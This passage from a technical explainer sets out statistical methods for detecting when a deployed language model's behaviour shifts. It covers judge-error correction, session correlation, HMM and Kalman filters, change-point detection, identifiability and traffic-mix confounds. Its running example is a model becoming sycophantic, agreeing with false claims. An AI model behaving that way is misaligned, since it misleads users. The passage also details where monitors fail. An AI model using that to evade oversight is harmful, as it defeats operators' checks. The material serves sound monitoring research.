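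| Method | Average estimate at a true rate of 2% | Standard deviation (points) | Average estimate at 6%, with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.5% | 0.08 | 9.5% |
| Human labels alone | 2% | 0.44 | 2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2% | 0.95 | 6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2% | 0.72 | 5% |
| PPI++ | 2% | 0.40 | 2.7% |

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled replies come from the same traffic as the rest. For behaviour this rare, however, both are worse than ignoring the judge and counting only the human labels. Even PPI++ helps little, making 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,220. A better judge would help much more. If its false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 2,500.

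The ranking changes when the labels are old. Lee and colleagues show that if the true rate changes but the judge's error rates stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. PPI++ does worst in the example because it relies heavily on labels that describe the old state. An operator who labels a fresh random sample every week would do best with PPI++, but one who can label only once needs the Rogan–Gladen correction, despite its noise.

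The sample also has to be random, or the operator has to correct for how it was chosen. Labelling mostly suspicious conversations finds more cases, but the simple average gap no longer applies to the rest of the traffic. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, though newer versions relax this assumption.

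A stronger judge can replace the human labellers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs a cheap judge on every item and a strong one, which costs eight times as much per call, on a sample. If the strong judge scores a fifth of the items, the two judges together cost about a third as much as using the strong judge on everything. The result is only as good as the strong judge, which may change over time, so Li also has it regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items.

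### Replies from the same session

Replies in one session share a user, a topic and a history, so their scores tend to resemble one another. Suppose that n replies come in sessions of m replies each, and that any two scores in the same session have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent replies, because each score is correlated with m − 1 others. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information:

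effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 replies in 100 sessions of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 357. A correlation of 0.2 would arise, for example, if the model agreed with false claims at a rate of 22% in about one session in eleven and never in the rest. Longer sessions add little, since a session of any length provides no more information than 1/ρ independent replies, which is five here. An operator who wants more evidence about a model version should score more sessions, even if that means scoring fewer replies in each.

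Judge error and correlation between flags together remove most of the margin between the two states. With a perfect judge and 1,000 independent replies, the expected count after a shift is 9 standard deviations above normal. The imperfect judge reduces this to 3.8, and a correlation of 0.2 between flags in the same session reduces it to 2.3. The effective sample size is an approximation, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it in place of the real number of replies in a likelihood is a rough heuristic. The paper recommends modelling the variation between groups directly.

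The strength of the dependence varies greatly between scores. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured 66 properties of the turns in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chat services. The average correlation between consecutive turns ranged from 0.06, for how far the meaning moved from one turn to the next, to 0.93, for running totals. It reached 0.91 for averages over the last 20 turns, because consecutive averages share 19 turns. Of the associations that looked statistically significant when Schessl treated turns as independent, 42% were no longer significant after correcting for dependence. Five users is a tiny sample, so an operator should estimate the correlation for each score from its own logs. Schessl prefers to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, which preserves the dependence within them.

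### How much identical runs differ

Scores vary even when the model, settings and tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built on three models through the same 500 programming tasks, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. At temperature zero, an agent built on Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the tasks in one run and 25.2% in another. The runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. These ranges don't carry over directly to the running example, because a behaviour with a rate of 2% would vary less in absolute terms.

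Scores vary most between runs on small tests. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-language model, ran each benchmark three times and found that almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on a test with only 100 questions the standard deviation was as high as 4.2 points. In *AgentLens* (2026), most of the variation between five runs of the same agent came from whether it completed borderline tasks, and less came from the judge's scores, so a more consistent judge would not have removed most of the variation.

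Tests that repeat the same tasks understate the noise in a log, where the prompts keep changing. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the variation between runs from the variation between problems by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems with two prompts. Most of the uncertainty about performance on new problems came from which problems were in the test, so repeating the runs could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23%.

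Live logs contain both kinds of noise, and they also reflect changes in users and settings. In the ChatGPT logs that Williams and colleagues studied, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next. For the quarter of behaviours that changed most, the difference between models was larger than the weekly variation. OpenAI also edited system prompts while the same model was in use, so some of the weekly variation may reflect real changes in the deployment.

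## How a filter estimates the hidden state

*Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) distinguishes filtering, prediction and smoothing by the data each one uses. Filtering estimates the present state from all the scores so far. Prediction uses the same scores to estimate a future state. Smoothing estimates a past state using later scores as well. During OpenAI's sycophancy incident, an engineer who wanted to know on Saturday whether the new version was misbehaving had a filtering problem. Working out a week later exactly when the behaviour had started was a smoothing problem. An alarm has to rely on filtering, because the later scores don't exist yet.

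Engineers have used filters since the 1960s to track things they can't observe directly. A GPS receiver, for example, typically uses one to work out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Tracking a language model's dispositions is harder in one respect, because no law limits how they change in the way the laws of motion limit where a car can be a second from now.

The filter assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each score depends only on the state at that moment. Under these assumptions, the current probabilities contain everything in the past scores that is relevant to predicting future states and scores, so the filter doesn't have to reprocess a growing log after every reply. The second assumption is doubtful for interaction logs, where scores from the same session are correlated.

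### Predicting and updating

In a hidden Markov model, the filter repeats two steps. Take the two-state case, and let p be the probability that the model was in the shifted state at the last reply. Let h be the probability that a normal model shifts before the next reply, and g the probability that a shifted model returns to normal. These two numbers are the transition model. The prediction step gives

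predicted p = (1 − g) × p + h × (1 − p)

The next score then arrives. The emission model gives it a probability of e₁ in the shifted state and e₀ in the normal state. The update step gives

new p = e₁ × predicted p / (e₁ × predicted p + e₀ × (1 − predicted p))

The division, called normalising, makes the probabilities of the two states add up to 1. With more than two states, the prediction step adds up the probabilities of reaching each state from every possible previous state. The update step then multiplies each total by that state's emission probability before normalising.

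*Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a toy example with simpler numbers. A researcher wants to infer whether each day was hot or cold from a man's diary of how many ice creams he ate each day. The probability that the first day is hot is 0.8. After that, the probability of a hot day is 0.6 if the previous day was hot and 0.5 if it was cold. The probability that he eats three ice creams is 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold day, and the probability that he eats only one is 0.2 on a hot day and 0.5 on a cold day.

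If the diary records three ice creams on the first day, the probability that the day was hot is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 94%. The prediction for the second day is 59%. If he then eats only one, the update lowers that to 37%. If he eats three again on the third day, smoothing raises the estimate for the second day slightly, to 40%, because a hot day is a little more likely after a hot day than after a cold one.

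This recursion, known as the forward algorithm, avoids having to list every possible history of hidden states. With two states and 100 replies, there are 2^100 histories, or about 10^30, which is too many to list. The algorithm needs only about four multiplications per reply.

The prediction step matters most after a long quiet period. Suppose shifts in the running example last 4,000 replies on average and begin once in every 396,000 normal replies, so that the model is in the shifted state 1% of the time. An operator who left out the prediction step and only multiplied likelihood ratios would become more and more certain that the model was normal. After 1,000 replies with 20 cases, the odds of a shift would be about 1 to 15 billion. If the model then shifted, it would take about 880 replies of average evidence to bring the odds back to even. The prediction step moves a little probability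 back to the shifted state before each reply, so the estimated probability of a shift never falls below about 0.006%. From there, it would take about 360 replies of the same evidence to reach even odds.

If a state lasts only five replies, the prediction step quickly weakens the effect of earlier replies on the estimate. Suppose again that the model is in this state about 1% of the time. One case raises the probability from 1% to 2.9%, but after five ordinary replies it falls to 1.4%. Such a state is nearly impossible to detect with this score, because a stay of five replies contains only 0.3 cases on average.

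### One log, two conclusions

Suppose an operator puts the probability of a shift at 1%, and the judge then flags 10 of the next 100 replies. Transitions have little effect over 100 replies, so the operator can ignore them and multiply the likelihood ratios. The table compares an error-free judge with the imperfect one described earlier.

| | Judge without errors | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
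| Probability of a flag, normal and shifted | 2% and 6% | 6.5% and 9.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 3 | 1.46 |
| Likelihood ratio of an unflagged reply | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| Likelihood ratio of the whole log | about 1,390 | about 2.4 |
| Probability of a shift afterwards | 93% | 2.3% |

With a perfect judge, a normal model would get only about two flags in 100 replies, so ten flags would be strong evidence that the model is not behaving normally. With the imperfect judge, ten flags are almost no evidence, because a normal model gets six or seven on average and ten is well within the usual range.

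Both answers are correct if the emission model is correct. If it is wrong, more data makes the estimate worse. Suppose the operator assumes the judge is perfect when it is the imperfect one, and the model stays normal. The judge will flag about 13 of the next 200 replies. The filter will count them all as real cases and raise the probability of a shift from 1% to about 87%.

One precaution is to give each piece of evidence less weight. *Belief at Risk* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents whose observations include emails, documents and market commentary, for which no one has a reliable emission model. The filter asks a language model how probable each hidden state is, given the latest observation, and reduces the answer's influence with a parameter below 1. The equivalent in the running example would be to raise each likelihood ratio to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 reduces 1,390 to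 37, and lowers the probability of a shift from 93% to 27%. This limits the damage from a bad emission model, but it also slows the response to a real shift, and it cannot correct a bias that is in the same direction at every reply.

### Slow changes and unfamiliar levels

A two-state filter cannot represent an intermediate rate such as 4%. If the rate of agreement with false claims rose steadily from 2% to 6% over 100 days, the filter would mostly favour the normal state for about 40 days and the shifted state after that. The change would come at a rate of about 3.7%, where the likelihood ratios of replies that agree with false claims and those that don't cancel out on average.

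The Kalman filter is designed for gradual movement. It treats the rate as a level that takes a small random step each day and that the operator measures with some noise. Let Q be the variance of the daily step and R the variance of the noise. The filter stores its current estimate, m, and the variance of that estimate, P. In the prediction step, m stays the same and P grows to P + Q, because the level may have moved overnight. The update step then uses the newly observed rate, y:

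K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

new m = m + K × (y − m)

new P = (1 − K) × (P + Q)

The number K, called the gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards each new observation. Suppose the operator computes the rate each day from 1,000 replies scored by a perfect judge, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. If the operator also assumes that the level moves by about 0.1 points a day, the gain settles at about 0.20, after which the estimate is a weighted average of past rates.

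With that gain, the estimate lags only 0.16 points behind a rate that rises steadily by 4 points over 100 days. It follows a sudden jump much less closely. If the rate went from 2% to 6% overnight, the estimate would be 2.8% after one day and 4.7% after five, whereas a two-state filter could identify the shift from the first day's replies alone. A larger Q would speed up the response but make the estimate noisier.

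The Kalman equations are exact when both the steps and the noise follow a normal distribution. Counts of rare events do not follow one, and their variance nearly triples when the rate rises from 2% to 6%. Särkkä and Svensson note that the filter can be derived without assuming normal distributions, as the best linear unbiased estimator. The operator should apply the filter to batches of replies rather than to single scores of 0 or 1.

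A particle filter handles mixtures of gradual drift and sudden jumps. It represents the probability distribution with a large number of guesses at the hidden state, called particles. For every new batch of scores, the filter moves each particle at random according to the transition model, then weights it by how probable the scores would be if that guess were correct. It then draws a new set from these particles, choosing those with higher weights more often. For example, if three equally weighted particles have rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, observing 10 cases in 100 replies changes their weights to about 0.06%, 10% and 90%.

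A particle filter can use any transition rule the operator can simulate, such as a small step on most days and a large jump once a year. It takes more computation and adds some random error, and it may miss a rare jump if no particle lands near the new level. For a single rate, it is easier to divide the range into, say, 200 values and run a hidden Markov filter over them. Particles become worthwhile when the state has many parts, such as a separate rate for each kind of request.

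### Estimating the time since the last change

All these filters need a rule for what the rate becomes when it changes. Bayesian online change-point detection assumes only that the new rate is independent of the old one. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007), the hidden state is the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability that it drops, called the hazard, is 1/λ if changes arrive at random with an average gap of λ observations.

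For every possible run length, the algorithm keeps a summary of the data since that change and uses it to compute the probability of the new observation. It then splits the weight of each run length in two:

weight of run length r + 1 = old weight of r × probability of the new observation given r × (1 − hazard)

weight of run length 0 = the sum over all r of old weight of r × probability of the new observation given r × hazard

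Dividing these weights by their total turns them into probabilities. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the recursion as essentially the one used for hidden Markov models.

If each reply is scored 0 or 1, the filter summarises each run length by its number of replies and number of cases. Suppose a log of 1,000 replies contains 20 cases, five of them in the last 50 replies, and the operator's prior adds one case in 25 imaginary replies. If the model hasn't changed, the probability that the next reply is a case is 21/1,025, or 2%. If it changed 50 replies ago, the probability is 6/75, or 8%. Another case would therefore make the recent change more probable relative to no change.

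The whole log is about 27 times as likely if a change happened exactly 50 replies ago as if there was no change. That is not enough to conclude that a change happened there if changes come once in 10,000 replies, because the prior odds against a change at that particular point are about 10,000 to 1. The operator does not have to specify a shifted rate of 6%, but the algorithm has to learn the new rate from the few replies after the change.

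The algorithm suits sudden steps to new levels, such as the successive increases in ChatGPT's use of "goblin", better than it suits temporary faults. When a model returns to its old behaviour, a hidden Markov filter switches back to the normal state immediately, while this algorithm starts learning the rate again from its prior. The algorithm also splits a steady rise or fall in the rate into a series of short runs.

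The number of possible run lengths grows with the log, and so does the computation per observation. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. *Bagel* (2026) develops a faster version for linear models and tests it on counts of tokens generated by language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Token counts measure demand rather than behaviour, but the results show how much the detection delay depends on the kind of change. The algorithm placed changes at time intervals 400, 675 and 981, and detected them 7, 278 and 20 intervals later. The second change affected only the daily rhythm, while the other two also moved the average level.

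### Where the parameters come from

A filter needs its parameters, the transition and emission probabilities, before it can start. Särkkä and Svensson explain how a trial run can help find them. For a given set of parameters, the filter computes the probability of each score given the scores before it. The product of these probabilities measures how well the parameters fit the log, so the operator can compare different sets.

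The standard method for estimating the parameters of a hidden Markov model is the Baum–Welch algorithm, a special case of expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess at the parameters and uses smoothing to estimate how often the AI model was in each state and how often it moved between them. It then recalculates the parameters from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the parameters barely change. It works on logs without state labels. Gibbs sampling, a Bayesian alternative, alternates between drawing random values for the states and for the parameters, and so also measures how uncertain the parameters are.

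Neither method can learn the rate after a shift that has never happened, because even months of ordinary logs only let an operator estimate the normal rate. The practical choice is to set the shifted rate at the smallest change worth catching. The operator must also partly guess how often shifts happen, since a service may have only one or two a year. This guess matters less than the emission model. Lowering the prior probability of a shift from 1% to 0.1% delays the filter by about 86 replies with a perfect judge, whereas an error in the emission probabilities adds up with every reply.

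The number of states is harder to choose, because adding states almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. Analysts usually fit models with different numbers of states to the earlier part of a log, then compare the probabilities these models assign to the later part. The logarithm of each probability is that model's predictive log score, and higher is better. A good score does not rule out other sets of states that would also explain the data.

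Researchers have also learned agents' states from the order of their tool calls. *ATLAS* (2026) uses an algorithm that assigns two points in a run to different states only if different behaviour tends to follow them. These states may describe the task rather than the model. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a single state machine could reproduce the runs of all four chat models tested on one benchmark, and the structure seemed to depend more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model. An operator who fits hidden states to tool calls could therefore record a change of state when an agent switches from searching to editing, even though its dispositions haven't changed.

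*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes hidden Markov models among its methods for analysing the clicks of human test-takers. In its American data, more than 1,300 people attempted each task, so differences between people are not confused with differences between tasks. This gives researchers who study people an advantage over those who study deployment logs, where almost every request is different.

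### A filter applied to reasoning

Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, ran a filter with two states, high and low reliability, on the reasoning that open models wrote while solving mathematics problems. They aimed to estimate, before the model finished, whether its final answer would be right. They learned the emission probabilities from other problems, labelling every part of a solution by whether its final answer was right. They used smoothing only for later analysis, because it relies on text that a live monitor would not yet have.

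In all nine combinations of model and problem set tested, a filter that used only a numerical score, such as the model's uncertainty about its next token, gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average. But it was better than the best simple baseline at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones in only one of the nine. Ranking improved more when the filter used other evidence, such as phrases in which the model corrected itself. On the hardest problems in one set, these phrases raised the chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one by 11 percentage points.

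A filter can turn a score into a well-calibrated probability, but it cannot add information that the score doesn't contain. Song and colleagues also call their filter misspecified, because it assumes that scores are independent given the state, while each observation overlaps heavily with the one before. The filter was still useful, but they could calibrate it against final answers. An operator looking for a shift in disposition seldom has anything equivalent to calibrate against.

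### Hidden states in Claude and GPT-5.2

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues made the most direct attempt to fit a hidden Markov model to the successes and failures of current models. They took reasoning questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE-H (a multiple-choice reading test), and programming tasks from DS-1000 and MBPP. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each worked through the reasoning questions in one long conversation and the programming tasks in another, finishing one benchmark before starting the next.

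In their model, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the hidden state and the benchmark. The researchers fitted it to the first 70% of each session by Gibbs sampling and calculated the predictive log score on the remaining 30%:

| Number of states | Claude, reasoning | Claude, coding | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −72.43 | −21.54 | −70.20 | −25.63 |
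| 2 | −72.23 | −23.12 | −70.37 | −25.40 |
| 3 | −72.22 | −23.05 | −70.38 | −25.36 |
| 4 | −72.21 | −22.95 | −70.37 | −25.34 |

In the two cases where extra states helped, the score rose with each added state up to four, but the researchers stopped at three because the fourth added very little. Three states improved the score by 0.21 for Claude's reasoning and by 0.27 for GPT-5.2's coding, where they made the held-out results 1.3 times as probable. The strongest evidence in the table is against extra states, because three states made the held-out results for Claude's coding 4.5 times less probable.

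The next table gives the transition matrix for Claude's reasoning, with each of the three fitted states identified by its success rate. Each entry is the probability of moving from the state in its row to the state in its column before the next question:

| | To 0.950 | To 0.162 | To 0.660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.950 | 0.9778 | 0.0180 | 0.0042 |
| From 0.162 | 0.0120 | 0.9385 | 0.0495 |
| From 0.660 | 0.0300 | 0.0179 | 0.9521 |

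If these numbers were right, a filter could track the state closely. Suppose it starts by assigning a probability of 100% to Claude being in the best state. One wrong answer raises the probability of the worst state to 23%, and a second in a row raises it to 80%. The states in the running example are much harder to tell apart, because the rate of a rare behaviour rises only from 2% to 6%, whereas here the success rate falls from 95% to 16%.

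There is reason to doubt the numbers, however. Over a long session, this matrix would put Claude in the best state about half the time, the middle state 28% of the time and the worst state 23%, for an overall success rate of 69%. The researchers estimated an 89% chance of success on the next reasoning question. That figure could be higher because the session ended in the best state. But when the researchers shuffled the outcomes and refitted the model, they again got 89%, which suggests that Claude's success rate over the whole session was also near that level. The matrix may be inaccurate because the session contained too few failures to estimate the two weaker states reliably.

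The shuffling also bears on the study's main conclusion, that ignoring dependence between answers makes reliability estimates overconfident. With three states, the 95% interval for Claude's reasoning was 21.8 percentage points wide, clearly wider than with a model that treats answers as independent. A full shuffle destroys any dependence between neighbouring answers, so it should have narrowed the interval if dependence had made it wide. The interval instead widened slightly, to 22.8 points. Shuffling whole blocks, which preserves some of the order, gave 20.5 points. The wide interval therefore seems to come mostly from allowing three states, although the researchers take these results as a sign that their conclusion is robust to the order of the tasks.

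Their test on synthetic data supports that reading. They generated one set of outcomes from a hidden Markov model that stayed in the same state with probability 0.90, and another set of independent outcomes. The hidden Markov model's intervals were 16.2 points wide on the dependent data and 14.6 on the independent data, while the simpler model's were about 2.5 points wide on both. The extra states therefore widened the intervals almost as much when the outcomes were independent.

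The synthetic test shows that the predictive log score can detect strong dependence. On the dependent data, the hidden Markov model scored −716.73 and the independent model −737.65, which makes the held-out outcomes about a billion times as probable under the hidden Markov model. On the independent data, the independent model scored 0.30 higher. The gains of 0.21 and 0.27 on the real sessions are smaller than that difference, but the real sessions also seem to have had far fewer held-out outcomes, so the comparison could have missed a moderate dependence. A better check would be to shuffle the real outcomes many times, repeat the comparison on each shuffled version, and see whether the gain in the original order is unusually large.

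Even a clear gain would not show what the states represent. The benchmarks came in a fixed order, and a run of hard questions would have the same effect on the model's estimates as a stretch in which the conversation history made Claude perform worse. Asking Claude each question in a fresh conversation would help separate the two, because it would remove the effect of the history without changing the difficulty of the questions.

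Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and caution that it is not "direct evidence of real-world context accumulation", because the sessions followed a script. The study also had no known time at which either model changed, so it could not measure how quickly a filter would detect a shift or how often it would raise false alarms.

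## Whether logs can identify the state

A filter produces a probability for each hidden state from any log, even when two very different accounts of the model would generate the same data. Identifiability rules out such cases. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) defines parameters as identifiable if any two different values of them give the data different probability distributions. To check this, one assumes the distribution is known exactly, as if the log were infinitely long, and asks whether it determines the parameters.

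Having too little data is a separate problem. A session of 20 replies is seldom enough to tell whether a model agrees with false claims 2% or 6% of the time, but 1,000 replies are, so the two rates are identifiable. But if the imperfect judge flags 9.5% of replies, either a real shift or a higher false-positive rate could be the cause. Another million flags would only make the 9.5% estimate more precise, so the operator needs a different kind of data, such as human labels.

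An operator can also identify the parameters without knowing the present state. Millions of sessions might establish that a model spends 1% of its replies in a shifted state that lasts five replies on average, but not whether a particular session is in that state now. More sessions improve the parameter estimates, but each episode still provides only five replies of evidence on average.

### Two states that look like one rate

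Suppose the hidden state has no persistence, so that every reply has the same probability π of coming from the shifted state, whatever the state was before. With a rate of e₀ in the normal state and e₁ in the shifted one, the probability of a case is the same for every reply:

overall rate = (1 − π) × e₀ + π × e₁

When the scores are independent, the operator can learn only the overall rate from them. This isn't enough to determine the three numbers the operator wants, which are the rate in each of the two states and the share of replies in one of them. For example, an overall rate of 2.2% fits a model that is in a state with a 6% rate for one reply in twenty and a state with a 2% rate otherwise. It also fits a model with a 22% rate for one reply in a hundred and a 2% rate otherwise, or one with a constant rate of 2.2%. Any given sequence of ones and zeros has the same probability under all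 three models, so no filter can distinguish them.

One score is enough if the operator already knows both rates. With rates of 2% and 6%, an overall rate of 2.2% means that π is 5%. The running example has assumed that the operator knows the rates, but in practice they have to be estimated from other data, such as labelled replies saved during an earlier incident.

If the state persists, the cases cluster, and the clustering contains the missing information. Let h again be the probability of moving from normal to shifted before the next reply, and g the probability of moving back. The quantity 1 − h − g measures persistence: it is 0 when the next state does not depend on the present one, and close to 1 when both states last a long time. The covariance of two consecutive scores, which is the probability that both are cases minus the square of the overall rate, is

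covariance = π × (1 − π) × (e₁ − e₀)² × persistence

Multiplying the covariance of adjacent scores by the persistence gives the covariance of scores with one reply between them, so dividing the second covariance by the first gives the persistence. A measurement based on how often three cases occur in a row distinguishes a rare state with a very different rate from a common state with a slightly different one. With the overall rate and the two covariances, this gives four measurements for the four unknowns h, g, e₀ and e₁.

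Allman and colleagues prove that the distribution of three consecutive scores determines a two-state hidden Markov model with a yes-or-no score, except at special parameter values. The later *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) gives explicit conditions for any known number of states. The transition matrix must have full rank, and no state's emission distribution may be a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. For two states, these conditions require only that the persistence is not zero and the two rates differ.

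Even then, the data determine the states only up to relabelling. A sequence of ones and zeros doesn't show which state is "normal", so the operator has to name the states, for example by calling the one with the lower rate normal. This is easy with one score and harder with several, since one state might have more flattery but fewer needless refusals. Allman and colleagues warn that relabelling can cause serious trouble in Bayesian fitting. If a program swaps the labels halfway through its random draws, averaging the draws could give both states in the running example a rate of 4%.

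### Identifiable in principle

A parameter value chosen at random would almost certainly avoid the special values where identifiability fails, but it could still fall close enough to them to make learning difficult. Learning is impossible when the scores are independent, and *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021) describes three ways a two-state model can come close to this: one state may be very rare, the next state may hardly depend on the present one, or the two emission distributions may be nearly the same. Each of these shrinks the covariance above.

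They also prove how much data the worst cases require. Learning the emission distributions to a given small error requires 16 times as many observations when the gap between the two distributions halves or when the persistence halves, and four times as many when the smaller of the two switching probabilities halves. The bound applies to every possible estimator, so no fitting method can avoid this growth.

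For the state that lasts five replies and occupies 1% of the log, the covariance between consecutive scores is about 0.000013. The operator would need about 10 million pairs of replies for that value to stand two standard deviations above zero. The measurement based on three replies in a row would need about 200 million replies. An agent that gives 50 replies a day would take about 11,000 years to produce that many. A large chat service does produce that many, although scoring them all would be expensive.

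A faulty model version may stay in service for thousands of replies, and such faults may occur only once or twice a year. The log then shows two long stretches with different rates, and the operator can estimate both rates directly without relying on clustering. The operator can't tell from one incident how often such shifts happen, because that estimate depends on the number of switches in the log, not on the number of replies between them.

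### Several scores for each reply

An operator can also recover the states when they do not persist from one reply to the next, by scoring several behaviours in each reply. Allman and colleagues show that for two states and yes-or-no scores, three scores per reply are enough, again with rare exceptions, if the scores are independent of one another given the state. In the running example, the scores might record whether the model agrees with a false claim, exaggerates praise, and gives up a correct answer under pressure. If these behaviours occur in the same replies more often than their separate rates predict, a hidden state could explain why, regardless of the order of the replies.

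There are seven unknowns, π and two rates for each of the three yes-or-no scores. The scores have eight possible combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the operator can measure seven independent numbers. Two scores would give three measurements for five unknowns. However, having at least as many measurements as unknowns does not guarantee identifiability. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three states and four yes-or-no scores that has 14 unknowns and 15 measurements, yet infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data. Their own result guarantees identifiability for three states with five or more scores.

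The weakest assumption is that the scores are independent given the state. If one judge assigns all three, a long and gushing reply may mislead it on all of them, and the flags will coincide even without a hidden state. Scores from different instruments are less likely to share errors. In their work on human test-takers, Hwangbo and colleagues point out that two people can give the same wrong answer, one after following a systematic but mistaken strategy and the other after exploring with little effort. The two people's recorded actions still differ. An agent's tool calls can likewise separate runs that end in the same answer.

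All of these results assume that the number of states is known. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives a counterexample for when it is not. It splits one state into two, and each time the chain would have entered the original state, it enters one of the two at random, with fixed probabilities. The transition matrix then lacks full rank, and different pairs of emission distributions for the two states produce exactly the same distribution of data. For example, the 6% state could instead be a 3% state and a 9% state that alternate at random. Both versions predict the same scores, so the ambiguity does not make an alarm less accurate, but it is a reason not to read much into the number of states in a fitted model.

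When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, three states are harder to identify than two. Three states can't meet the conditions set by Gassiat and colleagues, because among any three distributions over two outcomes, one is always a weighted combination of the others. The theorem of Allman and colleagues covers this case, but it requires the distribution of five consecutive scores instead of three. This is another reason for caution about the three states fitted to Claude's reasoning answers.

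Even a correctly identified state may describe the user's topic and not the model, since a run of sensitive questions produces clustered cases too.

### Changes in what users ask

Suppose the judge makes no errors and the model agrees with false claims in 1% of its replies to ordinary requests and 10% of its replies to sensitive ones. If 11% of requests are sensitive, the overall rate is 0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 10%, or about 2%. If the sensitive share rises to 56%, perhaps because of a health scare in the news, the overall rate rises to about 6%. A shift in the model's disposition could produce the same increase, and collecting more scores would not reveal which of the two had happened.

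The operator can distinguish the two by using the requests, which are also in the log. One remedy, called stratifying, is to calculate the rate separately for each kind of request. If the rates are still 1% and 10%, there has been no shift. The other, reweighting, combines the new rates using the old traffic mix:

reweighted rate = sum over all kinds of (old share of the kind × new rate for the kind)

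Here that gives 2%, the same as before. Reweighting can also reveal a shift that doesn't show up in the overall rate. If sensitive requests fell from 11% to 2% of the traffic while both rates rose by 69%, the overall rate would stay at 2%, but the reweighted rate would be about 3.4%.

A filter can make the same correction by using a separate emission model for each kind of request. In the earlier example, 60 cases in 1,000 replies gave a likelihood ratio of about 400 billion to 1 in favour of a shift. If 560 of the requests were sensitive, and 56 of the cases came from them, the result changes. A shift that tripled the rates, from 10% to 30% for sensitive requests and from 1% to 3% for the others, would produce an average of 168 cases among the sensitive requests alone. The likelihood ratio becomes about 10^30 to 1 against a shift.

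Both remedies require overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of request must appear in the log both before and after the suspected change. If sensitive requests disappear, for example because the operator blocks them, the new rate for them could be anything from 0% to 100%. The reweighted rate could then be anywhere between 0.9% and 11.9%, and only an assumption about the missing requests can narrow that range. A kind of request that first appears after the change has no earlier rate for comparison.

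Thin overlap makes the estimate noisy. If only 10 of 1,000 requests are sensitive, those 10 replies still receive 11% of the weight. The reweighted rate has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.43 when 110 are sensitive. The operator would need about six times as many replies to match the precision of the second case.

The categories also have to be narrow enough. Suppose sensitive requests were split evenly between medical questions, where the rate is 5%, and legal ones, where it is 15%. If the medical questions disappeared, the rate for sensitive requests would rise from 10% to 15%, and an operator who used only the broad category would wrongly infer a shift. Splitting the category solves that problem but leaves fewer replies in each part and less overlap. If the operator keeps splitting, nearly every prompt ends up in its own category and there is no overlap.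 At some point the operator has to assume that the remaining differences between prompts don't matter, and the log can support that assumption but can't prove it.

### Users who adapt to the model

Stratifying works best when the model does not influence which requests arrive, but deployed models often do. According to Xie, statisticians can't treat the interactions as interchangeable draws, partly because users adapt to earlier answers.

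The assistant in the earlier example agrees with false claims mostly after a user disputes its answer. If an update made its first answers blunter, users might dispute them more often, raising the overall rate of agreement with false claims from 2% to 6%. Stratifying the logs by whether a dispute occurred would correctly indicate that the model's disposition to agree had not changed. But an operator would be wrong to blame users for the increase, because the update caused the additional disputes.

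Comparing only the first reply in each session limits the problem, since the opening message can't depend on anything the model says later in that session. Earlier sessions may still affect the comparison, because people who have learned that an assistant gives in easily may ask it different questions or stop using it. The comparison is therefore most reliable in the first days after an update.

A stronger remedy is to run the old and new versions at the same time and assign users to them at random. The two groups then begin with the same traffic mix, apart from random variation, so differences beyond that variation in how the versions answer opening messages come from the update. If the groups later begin to ask different things, the update caused that too. Random assignment needs two versions to compare, so it does not help with a state that develops during a conversation, where the user's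 messages and the model's replies shape each other at every turn. To study such a state, the operator would have to give the model the same message after different histories, using fixed inputs instead of live traffic.

### Behaviour that leaves less trace

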